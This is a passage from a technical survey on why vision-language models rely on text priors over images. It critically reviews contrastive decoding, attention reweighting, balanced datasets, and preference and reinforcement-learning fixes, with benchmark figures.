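Correcting too strongly makes captions worse. When Favero and colleagues made the contrast grow five times as fast, the share of present objects that the captions mentioned fell from 55.0% to 45.5%, and the captions contained more invented objects than with the best setting. The model may leave out the things that anyone would expect. In a picture of a man walking a dog on a leash, it may not mention the man, because the leash already makes him probable without the picture.

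### Are the gains on POPE real?

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce object hallucination and that its gains on POPE have two other causes.

The first is a shift towards "yes". On one of POPE's sets, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers yes to only 39.2% of the questions, although yes is the correct answer to half of them. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered yes too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Even on the first set, the published figures imply that VCD, which is meant to reduce hallucination, increased the share of absent objects that the model wrongly reported from 2% to about 8%.

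The shift happens because a noisy picture mostly makes the model answer "no", and the formula then pushes the answer away from "no" whether or not the object is there. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the first set from 86.7% to 90.2%, a larger gain than VCD's.

The second cause is the cutoff. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with ordinary sampling, where the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA is asked about a phone that isn't there and assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The cutoff eliminates this error by removing "yes", without any contrast. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gives the same result.

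In Yin and colleagues' figures for sampling, the cutoff alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across three models and three sets of questions, and full VCD raised it by 2.0. The cutoff therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain, whereas they say it accounts for nearly all.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to captions and newer models in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They also tested self-introspective decoding (SID), whose comparison run keeps only the image tokens that seem least important. The table gives the share of captions with an invented object. The VCD and SID results use the cutoff, with β = 0.1.

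| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cutoff only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best for every model, and it needs only one run. In VCD, adding the contrast to the cutoff made the captions worse.

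Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the contrast in their tests with replaced names and sayings, so the objection about randomness doesn't apply to them. Those tests also have no yes/no tendency to shift. Their large gains are therefore good evidence that contrastive decoding can overcome a prior when the comparison run isolates the prior well. But later work on pictures has kept the weaker set-up. For instance, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) also samples its answers on POPE and uses a cutoff of 0.1.

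M3ID's gain on POPE may come partly from a shift in the other direction, toward answering no. M3ID raised the accuracy of an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 63.8% to 77.5%, but it also reduced the share of questions the model answered yes to from 83.7% to 61.8%.

### Which comparison runs favour the real object?

A contrast helps only if it raises the real object's score more than the invented object's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *CONCOR*. They confirmed that the cutoff and shifts towards "yes" distort the usual benchmarks, then built a test that avoids both. Each of its 2,000 questions about COCO photographs offers five objects, and in the main version only one of them is present. They compared the scores of all five before applying any cutoff.

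Besides VCD and SID, the tests covered ICD, which adds a misleading instruction to the comparison run, and AvisC, which uses the model's attention to alter how it represents the image. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Questions where the contrast favoured the real object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
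| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD shifted the model toward wrong answers more often than toward right ones, so increasing the contrast strength α lowered accuracy. SID corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 right ones wrong, but a stronger contrast lowered its accuracy too. SID and AvisC improved accuracy in all four models tested, while ICD lowered it in two.

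These results partly answer the criticism, because they show that some contrasts usually shift the scores toward the correct answer. But they may overstate the benefit. A comparison run that gave all five objects the same score would contain no information about the picture, yet with α = 1 the formula would still double the differences between the objects' original scores. Sampling would then pick the top answer more often, much as greedy decoding does. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of sampled answers, so some of the gain may come from this effect.

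Bendre and colleagues' data also suggest that SID carries some information about the picture. Among questions that LLaVA answered with "yes", SID raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.1 when the object was present and by 1.6 when it was absent. They dismiss this difference because whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in the increases. But only 7% of these "yes" answers were hallucinations, which keeps that percentage low even if the increases differ clearly between the two cases. VCD raised the log-odds by 3.6 and 3.3, so it barely distinguished them.

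### Increasing attention to the picture

Another approach changes the attention weights inside the network. It multiplies the weights on the image tokens by a factor *k* and rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one. If the picture had a share *s* of the attention, its new share is

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

Doubling the weights on the input raises a 20% share of the total to 33%. This needs no second run, so it adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals.

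Giving the input more weight while the model is answering has had mixed results. In the reasoning tests covered earlier, doubling the image's attention weights helped a model take account of a swapped picture, but did little to correct a false statement planted in its reasoning. Fang and colleagues cite some studies that found more attention to the image reduces hallucination, and others that found the model's preference for the text persists.

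Extra attention to the image may not help when the wrong answer is also in the picture. In one example, women are playing soccer and men are playing volleyball, and the wrong answer is "volleyball". Raising the weight of every image token strengthens the evidence for both sports, but the model needs to work out which one the women are playing.

Some methods instead move attention away from background tokens, where it often concentrates. Xiao and colleagues argue that these tokens hold useful information about the scene, and that suppressing them makes attention concentrate in other, unpredictable places. Their method, ACE, adjusts the scores of output tokens rather than attention. It pastes an out-of-place object into the background, such as a car on a soccer field, and identifies the image features that stay the same. It then penalises output tokens that the altered image makes more likely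 and rewards those that the stable features make more likely.

The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 48.3% under greedy decoding to 40.4% with ACE. Greedy decoding is already deterministic, so removing randomness can't explain the gain, though shorter captions could explain part of it. The penalty alone lowered the share to 45.2% and the reward alone to 42.8%, so in this case strengthening the picture's signal apparently helped more than weakening the prior.

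Xiao and colleagues say that ACE does more than make models answer "no" more often on POPE, but their figures for LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial set suggest otherwise. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that the share of "yes" answers fell from 54% to 38%. The model wrongly reported about 4% of absent objects instead of 24%, but it missed 27% of the present ones instead of 16%. For LLaVA-NeXT, the published accuracy and F1 can't both be right, because an accuracy of 85.68% on a balanced test implies an F1 of at least 83.3%, and the reported F1 is 82.89%.

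Amplifying selected attention heads and steering along a learned direction, both covered earlier, also change a model's internal computation while it answers. So do the methods that reduce how much text Whisper produces from noise.

### Slower answers and lost knowledge

Contrastive methods roughly double the computation, because the model runs twice for every token. Xiao and colleagues timed several of them on LLaVA-1.5. Greedy decoding took 19.8 milliseconds per token, ACE 44.4, VCD 46.4 and SID 78.6. A 200-token description would therefore take about 4 seconds with greedy decoding and 9 with VCD. OPERA, a method that penalises overconfidence and sometimes goes back to rewrite its text, took 89.5 milliseconds per token.

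These times depend on the software as well as the method. Bendre and colleagues describe SID as needing less computation than methods with a full second run, because its comparison run uses far fewer image tokens, but it was slower than VCD in these tests. Favero and colleagues suggest processing the two runs side by side, which saves time but uses more memory. Users of closed models can't apply any of these methods if they receive only the finished text.

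The more serious side effect is that the model may lose useful knowledge. Fang and colleagues point out that the prior that causes biased answers also supplies much of what a model knows. If a user shows a model a blue strawberry and asks what colour strawberries usually are, contrastive decoding will push the answer towards "blue". In Xiao and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell sharply when they set the penalty to more than twice its recommended strength.

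### Telling the model to look

An instruction to look at the image takes little effort to add and can be used with any model, but it has little effect on a strong prior. In the tests on altered pictures described earlier, Vo and colleagues' instruction to answer only from the image barely helped. Alzahrani and colleagues' instruction helped slightly more, perhaps because it also warned of altered pictures. Worked examples in the prompt helped larger models much more.

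An instruction can't supply detail the encoder missed, and it can backfire when there is no image. When Asadi and colleagues told models to rely on the visual evidence, most nearly always described images that didn't exist. The success of "Answer Yes if possible" on POPE is also a reason for caution, because a prompt can raise a score without making the model use the picture any better.

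## Why does training favour the prior, and can it be changed?

Contrastive decoding and similar methods correct how a model weighs its input each time it answers, but the weighting itself comes from training. A decoder learns by predicting the next token of its training texts, such as captions that people wrote for photographs. Its loss on each token, in bits, is

loss = log₂ [1 / p(token | input, text so far)]

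The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the probability was 1/8. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, whether the improvement comes from the picture or from the words already written.

### How much loss can the input save?

Without the input, the lowest average loss a model can reach is the entropy of the next token given the text so far, written H(token | text). Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. With the input, the lowest loss is H(token | text, input). The input can save at most the difference between the two, which is the conditional mutual information:

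I(token; input | text) = H(token | text) − H(token | text, input)

Take the caption "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Word | Probability without the picture | Probability with the picture | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 12% | 48% | 2 bits |
| riding | 3% | 48% | 4 bits |
| wave | 12% | 96% | 3 bits |
| surfboard | 95% | 99% | 0.06 bits |
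| The other six words | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 bits |

Three of the caption's ten words account for nearly all of the reduction in loss from seeing the image. Averaged over all captions, this reduction is the mutual information between image and caption. The surfboard is as easy to see as the wave, but the preceding words already make it easy to predict. A model that learns to write "surfboard" from the text alone therefore has only slightly higher training loss, but it will also write "surfboard" when the man is on a bodyboard.

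The formula is exact, but it gives only an upper limit on what a model can gain from its input. The claim that training will leave a small gain unused is a conjecture about how networks learn, and it needs separate evidence.

### Examples that teach little about looking

Suppose a caption gives the number of legs on a dog, and one dog in a hundred has five. A model that assigns "four" a probability of 99% without using the image has an average loss of 0.08 bits on this word, so perfect counting can reduce the loss by at most that much. If every dog in the training data has four legs, a model that always predicts "four" has no loss, and counting can't improve on it.

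The training signal shrinks in the same way. When the correct token has probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A picture of an ordinary dog gives a gradient of 0.01 and a picture of a five-legged dog gives 0.99, so 99 ordinary pictures contribute as much as one altered picture. The model can also fit the ordinary pictures by making "four" more probable whatever the image shows.

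The early captioner whose errors matched a language model's before they matched an image classifier's fits this account.

### Decoders that ignore a useful code

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, ran into an extreme version of the problem. They trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a slightly random code and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from it. Training maximises

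average log p(sentence | code) − KL(codes for this sentence ‖ a fixed distribution of codes)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises information in the code. In nearly all runs, the second term fell to zero. The encoder produced the same distribution of codes for every sentence, and the decoder worked as an ordinary language model. This failure is called posterior collapse.

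Their explanation is that the decoder also receives the preceding words, which already predict the next one well. The code is noisy and hard to use early in training, so the decoder learns to ignore it. After that, almost no training signal reaches the encoder, so the code stays useless.

Weakening the decoder supports this explanation, because the code helped only when the decoder couldn't rely on the preceding words. When the decoder had access to those words, the autoencoder's loss on test sentences was 101, of which the code accounted for 2, while a plain language model's loss was 100. When the researchers hid all the preceding words, the autoencoder's loss was 125, of which the code accounted for 15, while the language model's was 135.

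One remedy is therefore to hide some of the preceding words during training, much as the captioning objective covered earlier hides object names. Another is to start with no penalty for using the code and raise the penalty gradually, but *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) notes that this often isn't enough on its own.

Unlike a variational autoencoder, a vision-language model is not penalised during training for using its input, the picture. Posterior collapse therefore shows that a strong decoder can ignore useful information, but it does not show that captioners ignore pictures for the same reason. The penalty may not fully explain posterior collapse, either. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes the mechanism as poorly understood and cites work suggesting that collapse can occur even when training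 maximises the exact probability of the data.

### Mismatched pairs and text pre-training

Some training pairs don't match, and a model that learns from them should trust its input less. If a tenth of the captions belong to other pictures, the best prediction for any picture is

0.9 × p(token | picture, text) + 0.1 × p(token | text)

A model trained on corrupted pairs should assign some probability to what captions usually say, however clear the picture is. Corrupted pairs caused hallucinations in the translation experiments described earlier, but how much they contribute to override in vision-language models is still conjecture.

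Most vision-language models also start from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text. Luo and colleagues point out that the later training on images with text uses several orders of magnitude less data. They argue that this preserves the language model's biases, especially when developers keep its weights fixed.

Despite the imbalance, text pre-training also helps models understand images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models of five sizes on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then added an image encoder and visual training. More text generally improved accuracy on visual questions. Models whose training text included code, mathematics or descriptions of the visual world did particularly well on tasks that depend on vision.

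These tests used ordinary benchmarks, where a good prior often helps, so they don't show whether more training text also makes a model worse on conflict items. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of text and test the resulting models on pictures such as the five-legged dog.

### Robot policies that ignore the instruction

Robots provide a useful test of whether models favour language or neglect redundant input, because the input they neglect is often the text. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements. A model that favours language should follow the instruction, while one that neglects redundant input should ignore it wherever the scene already determines the task.

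The mutual-information limit has the same form here. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) both derive an upper bound on how much dropping the instruction raises the lowest possible training loss. The bound is H(instruction | scene), the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known. It is 3.3 bits if ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, and zero if each scene appears with only one task.

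*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, to compare models trained with and without instructions. Each scene has a single task in three of LIBERO's four parts, but in the fourth, Goal, a scene can have several, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on the stove.

| Part of LIBERO | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without instructions |
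|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

This shows where the instruction is redundant, but not whether a normally trained model ignores it there. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* tested that by replacing the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene. On Goal, the OpenVLA-OFT model carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. On Object, it did so at most 1% of the time and nearly always completed the scene's usual task. A single model trained on all the parts behaved the same way, so the difference comes from the scenes, not from separate training runs.

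Factors other than redundancy also matter. Another model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of Object trials, completed the usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that several robot models depended less on the instruction when the scene made the task clear, though the size of this effect varied widely between models. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the models' late layers with over 99% accuracy, so the models had encoded the instruction even when it hardly affected their behaviour.

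In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the researchers also tried to make the instruction redundant by painting a coloured square on every training image from Goal, with one colour for each task. The square was enough to identify the task, so the model could have learned to ignore the words. But it still followed a contradictory instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares.

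Their explanation is that the model could already use instructions before this training, so it had no reason to learn the square. On this account, when two inputs carry the same information, the model relies on the one it could already use, which in a captioner is the text. *APT* instead argues that training tends towards ignoring the instruction because that solution is simpler. Both explanations are plausible but unproven. Because the experiment failed, the evidence linking redundancy to neglect remains a correlation across three parts of LIBERO.

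Lian and colleagues' remedy trains the model so that its actions reveal more about the instruction than the scene does. The quantity to increase is

log [p(action | scene, instruction) / p(action | scene)]

Average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on four tasks in an unfamiliar simulator. A new internal component accounted for 2.3 points of this gain. On a real robot, successes out of 30 rose from 21 to 25 with blocks of familiar colours and from 2 to 9 with an unseen colour. The method adds computation during training but none when the model is used. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes with several possible tasks as the more fundamental solution.

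### Balanced pictures and shifted answers

Researchers working on visual question answering tried to fix their data in a similar way. Singla and colleagues recount that models trained on the first version of the VQA dataset could answer questions correctly from the text alone. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues responded with VQA v2, which pairs a question with two similar pictures for which the correct answers differ.

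Balancing the answers in the training data makes the picture more useful for predicting them. If the answer to a type of question is "yes" 90% of the time, using the picture can reduce the average loss by at most 0.47 bits per answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, it can reduce the loss by a full bit, and guessing from the text is no better than chance. The spoken phrases in Zolkepli's training data for Whisper have the same purpose.

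A year later, Agrawal and colleagues rearranged the data into VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, most questions about sports might have the answer "tennis" in training but "skiing" in the test. This showed that models relied heavily on the answers that were common in training.

Training on balanced data did not make models use the image consistently. LLaVA-1.5's training data include the balanced dataset VQA v2, yet on *NaturalBench* the model often gave the same answer for two photographs that required different ones. A model trained on balanced answers also doesn't learn how common each answer is in practice, which would help when a picture is unclear. And a model can do well on a shifted test by avoiding the answers that were common in training, which would make it worse on ordinary questions.

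Other methods change how training uses the data. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) describes early attempts to reweight examples by how easily a model can answer them from text alone. Its own method selects questions that require the video and uses them for reinforcement learning.

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, trained models to predict the question as well as the answer. A question like "What is written on the bus?" is hard to predict without the picture, so using the picture can reduce the loss more. In a small model, this training increased the picture's effect on the log-probability of the answer by 9%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 77.4% on VQA v2 but fell from 69.5% to 69.0% on science questions. These are ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show whether the model became better at handling conflicts between its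 prior and the picture.

### Preference training with two pictures

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny on 10,000 such pairs about pictures. Training it without the pictures produced about the same score on a hallucination benchmark. The model had apparently learned which answers sound better regardless of what the picture shows.

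Their method, mDPO, adds pairs in which the question and answer stay the same but the picture differs. The worse picture is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. If p₀ is the model's probability before this training, the new term increases

log [p(answer | picture) / p₀(answer | picture)] − log [p(answer | crop) / p₀(answer | crop)]

Making an answer more probable with every picture leaves this difference unchanged, so the model can increase it only by treating the two pictures differently. But the model could do so just by making the answer less probable with the crop, or even with both pictures. Another term therefore discourages it from making the preferred answer less probable with the full picture.

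| Model and measure | Before | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, descriptions with an invented object | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% |
| Bunny, present objects mentioned | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, descriptions with an invented object | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, present objects mentioned | 51.8% | 55.1% | 52.4% |

The rows come from two benchmarks, so they describe different captions. Bunny improved, but its score for objects mentioned fell by 8 points, which the researchers consider minor. LLaVA mentioned slightly more objects than before training, so omission is a less likely explanation for its gain. Neither benchmark consists of pictures that contradict expectations.

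Luo and colleagues' method, Image-DPO, is similar but was tested on conflict items. The model being trained helps create its own data by choosing how to edit existing photographs and writing questions about the results. The researchers then corrupt each image by blurring it, pixelating it or changing its content. In their tests on ViLP, Image-DPO improved LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian and outperformed several other self-training methods.

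This is some evidence that the benefit extends to new conflicts, because the training pictures are not the ones in ViLP. The kind of damage probably matters, because a model can learn to be less certain whenever a picture is blurred without getting better at reading clear ones. A change of content is harder to detect without checking whether the answer fits the picture.

### Reinforcement learning on questions that need the picture

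Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for models with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, their scores for correctness give no reason to prefer one over another. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both kinds, where p is the chance that one answer is right:

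chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that five independent answers include both right and wrong ones is 94% when p is 50%, but only 5% when p is 99% or 1%. A model that always says dogs have four legs would therefore learn little from either ordinary dogs, which it always gets right, or five-legged dogs, which it always gets wrong.

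Singla and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the same 540 images. One set rewrites the original questions, two draw on smaller questions about each image, and one is based on the image alone. All eleven models they tested scored lowest on the last set, between 10.0% and 42.0%. The researchers say that open models fell furthest, but Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, had the highest score on that set.

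They trained a separate version of the model on each set, using 440 images, and tested it on the other 100. Accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points. On the questions written from the image alone, for example, it rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. On questions from sources not used in training, which included 40 ViLP items, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%.

The gains on new sources are encouraging, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that the training reduced reliance on text. The small models tested could rarely answer without the images, so the training had little successful guessing to remove. The reward also favoured correctly formatted answers, which may explain part of the improvement. An average score over all the new questions doesn't show how the models handle conflict items or what they lose on ordinary ones.

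### Does a better score mean better looking?

Ye and colleagues tested this by replacing the pictures during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with GRPO, then evaluated every version of the model with the real pictures. Accuracy before training was 17.5%.

| Supplied with each training problem | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real picture | 23.8 points |
| Text derived from the picture | 17.1 points |
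| No picture | 13.7 points |
| Grey rectangle | 12.5 points |

Training without any pictures produced more than half of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training with grey rectangles in place of pictures produced 78% of it. Better formatting doesn't explain this, because the proportions were similar on problems where the original model had already given a readable answer. The models still needed pictures in the test, so they evidently learned to make better use of the visual information they could already extract.

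Longer training can even harm perception. After 400 steps of training with real pictures, the model's accuracy on the geometry problems had risen to about 44%, but it correctly read a named point from both versions of a plot in about 41% of pairs, down from 45.5%.

The researchers then designed a task that can't be solved without using the picture. Each picture shows labelled points on a grid, with a question such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" A second picture changes one fact, which changes the answer in only some cases, so the model can't succeed by always changing its answer.

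After 30 steps of training on pictures with 8 or 12 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new pictures with 20 points rose from 42.5% to 74.0%, and after 100 steps it reached 87.5%. Training for 30 steps with grey rectangles in place of the pictures produced almost no gain. Keeping the pictures but adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain at 30 steps from 32.3 points to 12.0. This is strong evidence that a model learns to use the picture when the reward depends on it, and that it learns this less well when the text offers a shortcut.

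Mixing the new task with ordinary questions reveals the cost. The table gives results after 30 steps.

| Share of constructed questions | Gain in finding the point | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.9% |
| None | −1.0 points | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 points | 51.9% |
| All | +33.0 points | 41.9% |

The one-third mixture gave most of the benefit and kept ordinary accuracy slightly above its starting level, though below what ordinary training achieved. Each mixture was trained only once, so small differences between mixtures mean little.

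The skill carried over to other tasks with coordinate plots, where accuracy on pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. On marked plots and tables in other formats, accuracy changed by at most 5.3 points. General knowledge doesn't make any particular coordinate more likely, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would count a fifth leg.

The image encoder's weights stayed fixed during training, so the decoder received the same image tokens before and after. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simple navigation game. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on questions about the game rose from 42.2% to 51.9%, while the information a classifier could extract from the image encoder hardly changed. Training of this kind can correct failures to use image information, but it can't restore details the encoder has lost.

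### Rewarding predictions that depend on the picture

Instead of changing the questions, developers can change what training rewards. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, compares the model's probabilities for its own answer with the true picture and with a copy in which 60% of the patches are hidden. It then adds a reward for the difference:

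GRPO objective + γ × KL(p(answer | picture) ‖ p(answer | masked picture))

γ sets the strength of the extra reward. Average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's counting accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, but its score on one maths benchmark fell by 1.3 points. PAPO's headline relative gain of 17.5% overstates the usual benefit because it comes from a comparison with another training method, whose 7-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training.

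The extra reward is easy to exploit because the KL divergence has no upper limit and measures any change, useful or not. With γ = 0.02 and no safeguard, the larger model began to write words unrelated to the problem. With γ = 0.04, the smaller model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%. Hiding the whole picture made collapse happen sooner. The researchers suggest that hiding all of it encourages the model to attend to the picture regardless of what it shows.

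Their safeguard penalises randomness in the model's predictions for both the true and the masked picture. It prevented the collapse at γ = 0.02 but not at 0.04.

Even with the safeguard, PAPO could reward the recognition that triggers the prior answer. As in the earlier example, recognising a dog can increase the KL divergence by making "four legs" more probable. The reward for correct answers would counteract this only if the training data included dogs with an unusual number of legs. PAPO's benchmarks cover mathematics, logic and counting, but don't include pictures designed to contradict expectations.

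Models trained with PAPO did about as well as those with standard training, or better, on text questions with a noise image attached, so PAPO doesn't seem to make models use irrelevant images.

*PRPO* (2026) criticises PAPO for applying its extra reward equally to all tokens, although only a few depend on the picture. In the surfing caption, that would spread the reward over ten words when three carry nearly all the information. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates training on the tokens whose probabilities change most when part of the picture is hidden. The extra run with the partly hidden picture lengthened training of a 7-billion-parameter model from 15.5 to 17 hours.
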